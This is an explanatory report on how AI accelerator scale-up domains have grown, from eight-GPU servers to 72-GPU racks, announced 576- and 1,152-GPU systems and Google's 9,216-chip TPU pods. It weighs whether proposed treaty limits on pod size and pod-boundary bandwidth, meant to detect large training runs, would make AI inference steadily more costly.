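# Growing scale-up domains for AI inference and the cost of fixed cluster caps

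## What a scale-up domain is and what a cap would limit

A scale-up domain is a group of AI accelerators whose links are fast enough for one model to run across all of them at every layer. Accelerators are specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), that do the arithmetic for large AI models. For years, a domain was usually the eight GPUs in a single server. The chip maker NVIDIA now ships racks in which 72 GPUs form one domain. Google connects up to 9,216 of its own chips, called TPUs, in one network, according to *TPU superpod*, a glossary entry from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

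While these groups have grown, researchers who work on international AI agreements have proposed capping them. They want governments to be able to confirm that nobody is carrying out a large training run, the long computation that produces a new model. They also want to avoid restricting inference, the running of finished models for users. Any such cap would set numerical limits, such as the number of chips in a group or the megabits per second across its edge. Models have been getting larger and prompts longer, and the hardware changes every year or two. Whether a limit fixed today would hinder inference more with each of those changes depends on what the links in a group carry, and why.

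### Why one model needs many chips

The simplest reason is memory. A language model consists of weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and a chip needs them in its own fast memory to work at speed. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. NVIDIA's H100, for several years the standard AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. In *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, a survey of the links between accelerators, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) put the minimum for the weights alone at 13 H100s, assuming software can use 80 per cent of the memory. In practice, Meta used 16, in two servers of eight. On NVIDIA's later B200, which has 180 gigabytes, the minimum falls to six.

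Besides the model's weights, the chips must store intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word), because the model refers back to them when it processes later tokens. This store is called the KV cache, and each user's conversation has its own. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the example of an older model with 13 billion parameters. The cache for a conversation of 8,192 tokens fills 6.7 gigabytes, so four such conversations take up more memory than the model itself, which fills 26 gigabytes. Designers have since found ways to shrink the cache per token, but the total still grows with every token and every user.

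The second reason is speed, and here the two phases of inference differ. In prefill, the chips read the whole prompt at once. They use each weight for hundreds or thousands of tokens in one pass, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. In decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Every step means reading weights and the KV cache out of memory again, and doing rather little arithmetic with them. At small batch sizes (the batch is the set of requests that the chips serve together), memory sets the pace, and the guide's lower bound for a decode step is:

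time per step = (batch size × KV cache per request + size of the weights) ÷ total memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which chips can read their own memory, and total memory bandwidth is the sum over all the chips in the group. Twice as many chips can read the same weights in half the time, so a larger group is attractive even when the model fits in a smaller one.

### How the work divides

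A dense model such as Llama 3.1 uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one large block in many of its layers with a set of smaller sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. All the experts still have to be in memory. In DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token in each of these layers.

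A toy version of the model has eight experts per layer and runs on four chips. Each layer begins with attention, the step in which the model uses information from earlier tokens. Each chip holds a quarter of every attention weight matrix, uses it to compute a partial result, and must exchange that result with the other three chips before any of them can continue. This is called tensor parallelism. The experts run next. Experts 1 and 2 are on the first chip, 3 and 4 are on the second, and so on. If the router picks experts 3 and 8 for a token, the token's data go to the second and fourth chips, which run the two experts and return the results, while other tokens in the batch go to other chips. This is called expert parallelism. Both exchanges happen again in the next layer.

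Pipeline parallelism divides a model with less communication between chips. One group of chips holds the first half of the layers and another group holds the second half, so data cross between the groups once per pass instead of at every layer. Meta's 16-chip deployment used tensor parallelism within each eight-chip server and pipeline parallelism between the two servers.

The chips exchange data so often that each exchange must be very fast. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and Xu and colleagues assume two exchanges per layer. If the model must produce a token every 10 to 25 milliseconds and can spend a tenth of that time on communication, each exchange has 4 to 10 microseconds. The message for one token is about 33 kilobytes, so during decode a link's fixed delay matters more than its capacity. Capacity matters more during prefill. In their example of 8,192 tokens processed in one pass, each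 chip needs 235 to 470 gigabytes per second of bandwidth in one direction to finish an exchange within one or two milliseconds.

### Two networks of different speed

The scale-out network, InfiniBand or Ethernet, connects servers, racks or pods beyond the scale-up domain. In NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, each GPU can exchange 3 terabytes per second with the other 71 over NVLink, the company's scale-up link, and 0.45 terabytes per second over the scale-out network. Both figures add the two directions together (Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* counts NVLink this way), so each GPU can send about 1.5 terabytes per second inside the rack and 225 gigabytes per second out of it. The ratio is a little under seven to one. The GPU reads its own 288 gigabytes of memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, much faster than either network. An earlier technical post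 from NVIDIA gave higher figures for the same chip, 3.6 terabytes per second for NVLink and 22 for memory.

The 225 gigabytes per second comes close to the bottom of the range given above for Llama's prefill, and it covers most of the 117 to 235 gigabytes per second that Xu and colleagues calculate for an expert exchange in DeepSeek-V3. But the network has to sustain these rates, and scale-out traffic passes through several stages of switches, where it competes with other traffic. The delays are longer and vary more, which is the biggest problem in decode, where an exchange has only microseconds. Faster chips also finish their arithmetic sooner, which leaves less time for communication to overlap with it.

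A larger domain helps only up to a point, though. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a modelling study of data centres for very large mixture-of-experts models, finds that performance improves markedly once the domain is big enough to contain all the traffic between experts. Past that point, the traffic left for the slower network takes less than 1 per cent of the running time. Some of the modelled settings are for training, so the percentage is only a rough guide to inference. Still, a cap would do little harm to performance unless it kept domains below that size, which would push expert traffic onto the slower network.

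### Why anyone would limit the links

The proposals rely on a difference in how training and inference use these networks. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with 16 chips that hold two copies of a model, eight chips to a copy. In training, each copy processes different data, and the copies must combine their updates, called gradients, after every step to stay identical. In serving, each copy answers its own users without communicating with the other. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate the two flows for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients come to about 1.3 terabytes per step in each direction, or on the order of 100 gigabytes per second if a step takes ten seconds. A group of 72 GPUs serving the same model needs roughly 1.4 megabytes per second for the text going in and out. A limit between those two rates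 might therefore stop large training runs without restricting inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider training methods that communicate far less to be the main threat to this reasoning.

Three kinds of limit are possible, and they act on different traffic.

A cap limits how many chips, or how much memory or computing power, one tightly linked group may contain. The choice of unit matters over time because newer chips are more powerful. A cap of 64 chips allows more computing power with each new generation, while a cap in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match the group's computing capacity) allows fewer chips. A cap on chips also has to define "chip". NVIDIA sells each Rubin GPU as a package containing two compute dies, which are separate pieces of silicon, so a rack of 72 GPUs contains 144 dies.

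A size limit alone does little to restrict training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 16,000 H100s that were tightly linked only in groups of eight, and the scale-out network carried the gradients.

A boundary limit restricts that traffic directly. It caps the data rate into and out of a pod, the proposals' term for the group inside the boundary, but doesn't limit traffic within the pod. (Google uses "pod" for the largest group that its inter-chip links can join.) It also needs a limit on pod size, because a big enough pod could hold an entire training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore treat pod size and the data rate between pods as two settings of one mechanism. They want pods large enough for efficient inference and not much larger. They also point out that very small pods, such as those with four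 chips, would obstruct inference with large models, an effect some governments might want.

A link limit caps the data rate of each chip's links, as the 2022 US export rule did. It applies whenever a chip exchanges data, whether the chip is training a model or serving one.

| Traffic | Size limit | Boundary limit | Link limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor-parallel exchanges | Fast only within the permitted group | Free inside the pod | Slower |
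| Expert exchanges | Fast only within the permitted group | Free inside the pod | Slower |
| Gradients between training copies | Free to use the scale-out network | Throttled between pods | Slower |
| KV cache sent from prefill chips to decode chips | Free to use the scale-out network | Throttled if the two sit in different pods | Slower |
| Prompts and answers | Unaffected | Small enough to pass | Barely affected |

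The fourth row exists because some operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and move the cache from one to the other.

### What it means for a limit to cost more

A limit can worsen either the cost or the speed of inference without worsening the other. The cost per token is what the operator spends on hardware and power, divided by the number of tokens all users receive. Speed, or interactivity, is the number of tokens per second that one user sees. Larger batches lower the cost per token but slow each user's output. In the guide's worked example, a 30-billion-parameter model runs on 16 TPUs with 8,192 tokens of context per request. With four requests in the batch, a step takes at least 2.5 milliseconds, so each user gets up to 400 tokens per second. With 256 requests, a step takes 21 milliseconds and each user gets about 48 tokens per second, but the chips produce between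 seven and eight times as many tokens in total, so each token costs correspondingly less.

Suppose a size limit leaves a group with enough memory for the model and a large batch but too few chips to read the weights quickly. Customers who are content with 48 tokens per second might pay no more than before, but those who want 400 could not get them. A group that is short of memory can answer quickly, but it has space for only a few KV caches at once, so the hardware cost per token is higher.

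Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out how far extra chips can raise speed. When an operator splits the weights over more chips, the reading time falls in proportion. The exchanges between chips add a delay of their own, which in his simplified model grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips. At some point the added delay outweighs the saving, and beyond it more chips make the answers slower, whatever the customer is willing to pay. The fastest group size is:

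chips = (size of the weights ÷ (layers × exchanges per layer × delay per hop × memory bandwidth per chip))^(2/3)

With his values of four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per hop, Llama 3.1 405B on chips with Rubin's memory speed would run fastest on about 19 of them. That number is not a sound basis for a cap, because the formula describes a dense model with short prompts and the delay is a rough figure. The formula is more useful for showing how the best group size changes. With all else the same, doubling the size of the weights increases it by about 60 per cent, while doubling memory bandwidth reduces it by more than a third. If both grow, it isn't obvious in advance whether the best group will become larger or smaller. In the same mathematical model, running at top speed costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest setting.

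The cost of a cap is the difference between the best system it allows and the best system available at the same time without it. This can be measured as a price ratio at equal speed or a speed ratio at equal price. "Steadily more costly" means that the ratio grows from one hardware generation to the next, which can happen even as prices fall. If a million tokens cost $1.10 under the cap and $1.00 without it, and a generation later they cost 30 cents and 20 cents, users under the cap pay far less than before, but the cap's cost has risen from 10 per cent to 50. If the later prices were 22 and 20 cents, the cap's cost would still be 10 per cent. An unrestricted system, such as the 576-GPU domain NVIDIA has announced, counts in this comparison only once operators can serve models on it.

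## The vendors' case for larger domains

NVIDIA's argument for larger domains rests mainly on mixture-of-experts models, because expert parallelism produces frequent bursts of traffic among many GPUs. In its technical post on the Rubin chips, NVIDIA argues that these bursts overwhelm any network in which some GPUs are better connected than others, which leaves GPUs waiting for data and raises the cost of each token. The company proposes a network that connects every GPU in the rack to every other at the same speed, so that software can treat the rack as one large accelerator.

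The rest of the vendors' argument concerns reasoning models and agents. A reasoning model writes a long intermediate text before it answers. In NVIDIA's example, the model produces 8,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, which the company calls a conventional speed, and the user waits two minutes and 40 seconds. An agent uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, and each of its requests may include tens of thousands of tokens of history, tool descriptions and messages from other agents. In a later post on the Vera Rubin POD, a set of 40 racks designed to work together, NVIDIA predicts that AI systems communicating with one another will generate most tokens. Software reads faster than people do, so customers would have a reason to pay for output faster than a person can read.

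NVIDIA expects some users to pay a great deal. Its product page for the Vera Rubin rack divides the market into five price tiers, from free to $150, presumably per million tokens. Users of the free tier get a model with 235 billion parameters, while users of the two most expensive tiers get one with 2 trillion parameters and 400,000 tokens of stored context.

Only the point about experts directly concerns the number of linked chips. Faster memory on each chip also speeds up reasoning, and NVIDIA sells a storage rack that keeps the KV caches for agents' long contexts outside the GPUs. NVIDIA also promotes a way to handle expert traffic outside the scale-up domain. In the Rubin post, it says its Ethernet adapters let GPUs "participate fully in expert dispatch" over the scale-out network. It claims that its version of Ethernet completes uneven exchanges among many GPUs three times as fast as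 ordinary Ethernet.

Vendors make this case to customers, and none appears to have addressed treaty caps. Others have inferred that a cap on domain size would become more burdensome as domains grow. A vendor only has to show that its new system beats the old one, for whatever reason, but this inference holds only if the improvement comes from linking more chips.

### From eight GPUs to 1,152

On 18 March 2024 NVIDIA announced two systems built on its Blackwell chips. The DGX B200 was a server with eight GPUs, and the GB200 NVL72 was a rack that linked 72. In its press release, NVIDIA (2024) claimed that, compared with the H100 generation, the server ran inference on trillion-parameter models 15 times faster and the rack delivered up to 30 times the inference performance.

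These two claims are useful because they cover domains of different sizes with the same generation of chip, but they are thin evidence that linking 72 GPUs instead of eight doubled performance. In a technical post on the rack, NVIDIA describes the 30-fold gain as a projection. The figure is for performance per GPU on a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, with an input of 32,768 tokens, an output of 1,024 tokens and a new token every 50 milliseconds. The H100s used for comparison are in nine eight-GPU servers joined by InfiniBand. NVIDIA also credits part of the gain to FP4, a four-bit number format that Blackwell introduced. The press release has no test conditions for the 15-fold gain, so the two figures may not describe the same test.

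After that jump, the domain stayed at 72 GPUs for two product generations. The GB300 NVL72, which NVIDIA shipped in 2025, has more memory per GPU. NVIDIA introduced the Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026 and claims up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 NVL72, at a tenth of the cost per token. The test uses Kimi-K2-Thinking, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with about 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. The advantage is largest at high interactivity, where the older rack's cost per token rises steeply.

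None of this tenfold gain can come from a larger domain, because both racks have 72 GPUs. By NVIDIA's figures, each GPU's peak FP4 rate for inference rose from 10 to 50 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). Its memory bandwidth rose from 8 to 19.2 terabytes per second, and its NVLink rate from 1.8 to 3 terabytes per second. A cap of 72 packages would have allowed all of these improvements.

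NVIDIA still sells eight-GPU servers. A datasheet from the hardware supplier PNY shows an eight-GPU Rubin server producing ten times as many tokens per megawatt as an eight-GPU B200 server on the same Kimi model. If both tenfold claims hold, the server and the rack improved by the same factor, and the disadvantage of an eight-GPU cap did not grow between Blackwell and Rubin. The tests don't match well enough to settle this, since the server test uses 4,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens. NVIDIA says the rack does best on long outputs at high speed.

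The next increases in domain size have so far only been announced. At its GTC conference in March 2026, NVIDIA presented Rubin Ultra, a larger version of the Rubin GPU planned for 2027, with domains of 72, 144 or 576 GPUs. The 144-GPU version uses a new rack called Kyber. For Feynman, the generation planned for 2028, NVIDIA intends to connect eight Kyber racks into a single domain of 1,152 GPUs. SemiAnalysis has since reported a long delay to Kyber and the cancellation of the four-die Rubin Ultra, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*. However, NVIDIA told Shilov (2026) that its roadmap is "intact" (*Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

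| System | Announced | Packages in one domain | Memory | Link rate per package | Gain claimed, and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX B200 | March 2024 | 8 | 1.4 TB | 1.8 TB/s | 15× faster inference than the previous generation |
| GB200 NVL72 | March 2024 | 72 | 30 TB, including CPU memory | 1.8 TB/s | Up to 30× per GPU over H100 servers (projected) |
| GB300 NVL72 | 2025 | 72 | about 21 TB | 1.8 TB/s | 35× lower cost per token than the H200 |
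| Vera Rubin NVL72 | January 2026 | 72 | 20.7 TB | 3.6 TB/s, later 3 | Up to 10× lower cost per token than GB200 NVL72 |
| Kyber NVL144 (Rubin Ultra) | March 2025, as "NVL576" | 144 | about 144 TB | 7.2 TB/s | At least 4× the performance of a 72-GPU Blackwell rack |
| NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | March 2026 | 576 | about 576 TB | 7.2 TB/s | None given |
| NVL1152 (Feynman) | March 2026 | 1,152 | Not given | Not given | None given |
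| Google Ironwood | April 2025 | 9,216 | 1.77 PB | 1.2 TB/s | More than 4× per chip over the previous TPU |

The memory totals for Rubin Ultra assume four-die packages with one terabyte each. The link rate comes from *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*, in which The Next Platform projects that Rubin Ultra will double Rubin's original 3.6 terabytes per second. NVIDIA has since lowered the Rubin figure, so the Rubin Ultra figure may fall too. The 35-fold figure for the GB300 comes from NVIDIA's interpretation of independent benchmarks by SemiAnalysis.

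The fourfold gain for Kyber comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* and refers to performance in general. Doubling the number of packages in the rack accounts for a factor of two. NVIDIA's post presenting the two largest domains gives no inference gain for them. The most important question for a cap is how much better 576 linked GPUs would serve a model than eight separate groups of 72 with the same chips, and NVIDIA has not published an answer.

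### A domain of 256 small chips

NVIDIA's plans for inference also include a domain with far more chips and far less memory. It licensed the designs of Groq, which makes chips called LPUs for fast decoding, and hired most of Groq's staff in a deal worth $20 billion. The resulting rack, Groq 3 LPX, links 256 LPUs directly to one another. Each LPU has 500 megabytes of SRAM, memory that is very fast but takes up a lot of space on the chip. The whole rack has 128 gigabytes, less than half the memory of a single Rubin GPU. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion parameters would need eight racks, or about 2,000 chips, if it ran on LPUs alone.

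NVIDIA intends the LPUs to share the work with a rack of GPUs, as Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) explain in *Nvidia*. The GPUs compute attention and store the KV caches, while the LPUs run the experts. The two exchange data over Ethernet at every expert layer. To hide the delay, the system splits the batch into smaller groups, so the LPUs can work on one group while the GPUs work on another. NVIDIA claims that the combination delivers up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell on trillion-parameter models.

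Some caps would suit this design poorly. A limit of 72 chips would prohibit a rack of LPUs that has less memory than one permitted GPU, while a limit on memory would allow it. The effect of a boundary limit would depend on where inspectors drew the boundary. If they put the GPUs and the LPUs in separate pods, the limit would constrain the exchange between them at every expert layer.

### What "NVL576" means

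The number in NVIDIA's product names has sometimes referred to GPU packages and sometimes to compute dies, and 576 has been used for both. In March 2024 the company offered a configuration of eight GB200 racks in which NVLink connected all 576 Blackwell GPUs. A year later it presented "Rubin Ultra NVL576", a single Kyber rack. As heise online's *Kyber Rack* explains, NVIDIA got 576 by multiplying the rack's planned 144 GPUs by the four compute dies in each. By March 2026 the company had returned to counting packages, and it now calls the Kyber rack NVL144 and uses NVL576 for eight racks of 72 packages, with optical links between the racks. With four dies per package, the new NVL576 would contain 2,304 dies, four times as many as the 2025 system of the same name.

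NVIDIA renamed the Vera Rubin rack in the same way. It first called the rack NVL144, after its 144 dies. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI hardware, records that NVIDIA called it NVL72 at the CES trade show in January 2026 and that the proper name was unclear at the time. The Next Platform writes that counting dies confused both NVIDIA and its customers.

Large GPU counts can also refer to several domains sold together. NVIDIA's DGX SuperPOD for Vera Rubin has 576 GPUs, but NVLink connects only the 72 within each rack, and Ethernet connects the eight racks. The Vera Rubin POD has 1,152 GPUs in 16 of these 72-GPU domains. NVIDIA plans to put the same number in a single domain with Feynman's NVL1152.

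This could cause trouble for anyone who writes a limit into a treaty. Suppose negotiators in 2025 had wanted to permit nothing larger than the coming Vera Rubin rack, and had set a limit of 144 GPUs because NVIDIA called the rack NVL144. An operator who read "GPU" as "package" could then install a Kyber rack under the same limit, with 576 dies instead of 144 and, on the March 2026 design, about seven times as much memory.

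### Google and the other makers

Google's domains were already much larger than any of NVIDIA's. Google unveiled Ironwood, the seventh generation of its TPU, in April 2025 and opened it to cloud customers that November. Marini (2025) presents the chip as "purpose-built for the age of inference" in *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*. Up to 9,216 chips form one pod with 1.77 petabytes of memory, or about 192 gigabytes per chip. Google says the links between the chips remove data bottlenecks "for even the most demanding models".

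That memory is far more than one copy of a model needs. NVIDIA foresees mixture-of-experts models with 10 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 10 terabytes, which is less than 1 per cent of the pod's memory and would fit on about 53 Ironwood chips. KV caches for many users would need additional memory, but the launch post gives no example of inference that needs thousands of linked chips. Google's claimed performance gain is per chip, so it is not evidence of the value of a large pod. Google also sells Ironwood for training, where linking thousands of chips is easier to explain, and customers can rent much smaller slices of a pod for inference.

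AMD, Amazon, Microsoft and Huawei have announced their own scale-up systems. Huawei's include the CloudMatrix384, which has 384 chips, and the later Atlas 950 and 960. Competition gives each maker a reason to announce a bigger domain, whether or not current models need one. Tom's Hardware expects NVIDIA's optical links to make its systems more competitive with AMD's accelerators and the chips that large cloud companies design for themselves.

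### Why domains stopped at eight, then at 72

For a long time, the server's enclosure limited the size of the domain. NVIDIA's first GPUs with NVLink, in 2016, were wired directly to one another, so each additional GPU needed more links from the rest. Switches removed that problem because each GPU can reach all the others through them. In the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the official domain was still eight GPUs, although The Next Platform notes that two layers of switches could extend it to 256.

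Switches also limit the size of a domain, as the GB200 rack shows. Its 72 GPUs have 18 NVLink ports each, for a total of 1,296. Its nine switch trays have 144 ports each, also 1,296 in total, which leaves no port for a 73rd GPU. Designers can use extra switching capacity to connect more GPUs or to give each GPU faster links. In the Rubin generation, NVIDIA doubled the number of switch chips in each tray and used them for faster links, keeping the rack at 72 GPUs.

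The other constraint is copper's reach. Electrical signals at these speeds fade within a couple of metres, which confines a copper domain to one rack or two adjacent ones. Inside the Vera Rubin rack, 5,000 copper cables totalling more than two miles connect the GPUs to the switches. To fit more GPUs within copper's reach, engineers have to pack them more densely, which makes them harder to power and cool.

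Kyber is NVIDIA's attempt to do that. The compute boards stand upright, with four GPUs on each and 36 boards to a rack. A large circuit board called a midplane replaces the cables, with the GPUs in front of it and the switches behind. heise online suggests growing power consumption was probably one reason for the redesign. The midplane shortens installation, but it must carry thousands of fast signals without a fault, and SemiAnalysis attributes the reported delay to the difficulty of manufacturing it. Patel and colleagues also list a version in which copper would join two Kyber racks into a domain of 288 GPUs.

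Beyond that distance the links have to be optical. Glass fibre carries signals much farther than copper, but the parts that convert electricity to light cost money, use power and sometimes fail. Co-packaged optics (CPO) puts these parts in the same package as the switch chip, so the electrical signal travels only a very short way. NVIDIA says that in its Ethernet switches this cuts signal loss from about 22 decibels to 4 and makes the network about five times as power-efficient. Patel and colleagues say the company uses copper where it can and optics only where it must. They expect NVL576 to keep copper inside each rack and use optics only between racks. They expect the same for NVL1152, although NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that it will be "all CPO", meaning optical throughout.

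Optics solves the problem of distance, but a domain of this size still needs a second layer of switches. Data moving between GPUs in the same rack pass through one switch. Between racks, they pass through three, one in each rack and one in the upper layer. Each switch adds some delay, which does the most harm in decode. Switching also costs more. For links between racks to be as fast as those inside, each switch port facing a GPU needs a matching port facing the upper layer, which needs its own port to receive the link. Each GPU link therefore needs three switch ports instead of one, plus the optics. NVIDIA has built a working prototype, called Polyphe, from GB200 racks. Patel and colleagues nevertheless expect NVIDIA to make the Rubin Ultra NVL576 only in low volume, for tests.

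The links are also getting faster. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* that NVIDIA's scale-up bandwidth per rack is due to rise from about 130 terabytes per second with Blackwell to more than 1,000 with Feynman. If the Feynman figure refers to a Kyber rack, which holds twice as many GPUs, the added GPUs account for only a factor of two, and faster links on each GPU account for nearly a factor of four. A limit on the number of packages would affect the gain from added GPUs but not the gain from faster links.

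With optics, the maximum domain size therefore depends less on cable reach and more on what customers will pay for. NVIDIA has published maximums well above its standard product before. Hopper could link 256 GPUs when the standard was eight, and Blackwell could link 576 when the standard was 72. Neither maximum is good evidence of how many linked GPUs inference needed at the time, and the same caution applies to 576 and 1,152 today.

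## The case that a limit at the pod's edge costs inference little

If the rules on pod size allow it, an operator under a boundary limit can replace an eight-GPU server with a 72-GPU rack and use every link in the rack at full speed. Little besides prompts and answers has to cross the pod's edge, so supporters of boundary limits conclude that the limits would hardly affect inference, however fast the links inside a pod become.

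*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training "while preserving access to current, beneficial AI applications". The aim is to let people keep using AI during a halt. An agreement that made existing models much slower or more expensive would defeat that aim, and governments would have less reason to sign it.

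### From fixed sets to throttled pods

The idea began with a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues, in work for RAND, for "Fixed Sets", small groups of chips that manufacturers would link tightly to one another and make hard to network with any others. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, considered encrypted links between chips as a way to check how many accelerators work together and, if governments wanted it, to cap the number. They expected inference and smaller training runs to continue under such a cap. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, lists fixed sets and bandwidth bottlenecks among the mechanisms that could make a chip less useful in restricted regions.

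A limit built into chips does not affect the chips already in data centres, and it is hard to change later. Scher and Thiergart therefore put the limit in the network equipment around each pod instead. A physical switch on this equipment would select either an ordinary speed, such as 400 gigabits per second, or a low speed, such as 1 megabit per second. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the setting without seeing the operator's code, weights or data.

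Scher and Thiergart suggested limiting a pod's connection to 1 megabit per second, or 125 kilobytes per second, each way. They started from Llama 3.1 405B and a pod of 128 H100s, the number of chips that held one copy of the model during most of its training. In Meta's tests, 16 GPUs processed about 5,000 prompt tokens per second, so 128 would process about 40,000. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so each token can be identified with 17 bits, and the prompts amount to 85 kilobytes per second. Answers need only 17 kilobytes per second, because decode is slower than prefill. To exchange gradients during training, the same pod would need 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, about 1.5 million times as much as the prompts.

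They offered this number as an illustration, and it has weaknesses. They extrapolated from a test on 16 GPUs to a pod of 128, although throughput per GPU probably changes with pod size, and they call this a major source of error. The pod size comes from a training run, not from a measurement of how many chips inference needs. The limit also leaves less than 50 per cent headroom above the estimated traffic, and that estimate covers only text.

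*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, also bases its limit of about 100 kilobytes per second on text, arguing that today's AI agents don't need to stream video. But even text can be slow to transfer at such rates. A prompt of 100,000 tokens is roughly 400 kilobytes of ordinary text, so at 125 kilobytes per second it would take more than three seconds to enter the pod, even if nobody else were using the connection.

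### The gap for DeepSeek-R1

Sarbakysh and Moskvin repeat the comparison for DeepSeek-R1, a newer model, and faster hardware. They estimate the gradient traffic at about 10^11 bytes per second, counting both directions.

For inference, they assume a throughput of 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, which they describe as the order of magnitude that SemiAnalysis measured, or an upper bound on it. A node of 72 GPUs handles 720,000 tokens per second, which at two bytes per token is 1.44 megabytes per second, or about 10^6 bytes per second. Training therefore needs around 100,000 times as much traffic as inference.

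This gap is large but much smaller than the factor of 1.5 million from 2024. Nearly all of the change comes from inference, since the gradient traffic is almost the same in both calculations. The text traffic rose from 85 kilobytes per second for 128 chips to 1.44 megabytes per second for 72, which is about 30 times as much per chip. Newer chips, better software and a model that uses only some of its weights for each token presumably all contributed. A rack running at this speed would need more than eleven times the 125 kilobytes per second that Scher and Thiergart suggested. A boundary limit somewhere in the gap would still restrict inference very little, but the 2024 number would now be too low, and somebody would have had to raise it.

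### What the prototype measured

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also built a small version of the mechanism. They rented two nodes from Microsoft's Azure cloud and connected them by Ethernet. Each node had two A100s, the generation of NVIDIA chips before the H100. A program on each node counted the bytes entering and leaving and reported every 15 seconds. The researchers mostly used five-minute averages.

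Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran three kinds of inference. Llama 2 70B answered text prompts, Stable Diffusion XL produced images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and Wan2.2 produced video clips of about five seconds. Text traffic averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, and image traffic reached about 700 kilobytes per second during bursts. Video produced less traffic than images because each clip took so long to compute, which left long gaps between transfers. Ordinary training on the same nodes averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. They concluded that a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second would allow all three kinds of inference but keep training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

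The most useful results are for images and video, which Scher and Thiergart had worried operators might have to stop generating under a boundary limit. They considered this drawback substantial but perhaps acceptable. In the prototype, a limit eight times as high as theirs was enough for both.

However, the nodes were small and the load was light. In the comparison of text and images, the text model received one query every two seconds and replied with about 500 words, so the node produced about 250 words per second. By contrast, each GPU in the DeepSeek estimate handles 10,000 tokens per second. Images, at the same rate of one every two seconds, took up 70 per cent of the permitted traffic. If a rack of 72 GPUs produced as many images per GPU as the two A100s did, its traffic would be about 25 megabytes per second. Even for text, the 1.44 megabytes per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate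 for DeepSeek-R1 exceeds their own limit.

The limit of 1 megabyte per second is therefore a result for nodes with two GPUs, and a treaty could not simply apply it to a rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a default of 1 to 10 megabits per second (at most 1.25 megabytes per second), but would let an operator negotiate a higher threshold by showing that its inference needs one. Operators running 72-GPU racks at full speed would routinely need this exception.

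The paper acknowledges other gaps. Its models fit on one or two GPUs, while companies often serve large models on dozens of GPUs across many nodes. It didn't account for KV caching or similar optimisations. It also names inference at the leading AI companies as a major unknown, because that could produce much more traffic than its tests did. The experiment measured prompts and answers crossing a boundary, but it didn't include a large mixture-of-experts model with experts spread over several servers. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would make such a model unusable if inspectors drew the boundary around each eight-GPU server, but it wouldn't restrict the expert traffic if they drew the boundary around the whole group of servers.

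The prototype is also not an independent check on the earlier proposal. Scher and Thiergart wrote that proposal as members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), and Scher supervised Sarbakysh and Moskvin's work. There is some evidence from commercial practice, though. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures limit outgoing traffic to make a model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic runs a commercial service with these measures in place, but they restrict only outgoing data, and Scher and Thiergart expect limits of this kind to apply to a whole data centre more often than to small pods.

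### A limit for a whole rack

The most generous proposal is also the only one designed around a current rack. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a company developing such a system, uses one GB200 NVL72 as the pod. The model has 6 trillion parameters, Lucid's estimate for Anthropic's Fable, and uses 400 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 6 of the rack's 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory. That leaves about 7 terabytes for KV caches and other working data, so the model never has to communicate with a second pod.

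The pod's computing power determines how much text can usefully enter it:

incoming data per second = operations per second ÷ (2 × parameters used per token) × bytes per token

Lucid assumes that the rack does 360 petaflops of useful work, half its figure for the peak eight-bit rate. Each token needs 2 × 400 billion operations, so the rack can read 450,000 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, the text comes to 1.8 megabytes per second. Lucid triples this to allow for encryption, formatting and repeated transmissions, which gives 5 to 6 megabytes per second. Images need 50 to 150 bytes per token, so a rack that mostly read images would take in 30 to 60 megabytes per second.

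Less data leaves the rack. Memory bandwidth allows about 90 decode steps per second, so with more than 1,000 conversations in progress the rack generates about 100,000 tokens per second, or 1 to 2 megabytes of text. Some customers also want embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and these can raise the total to about 10 megabytes per second.

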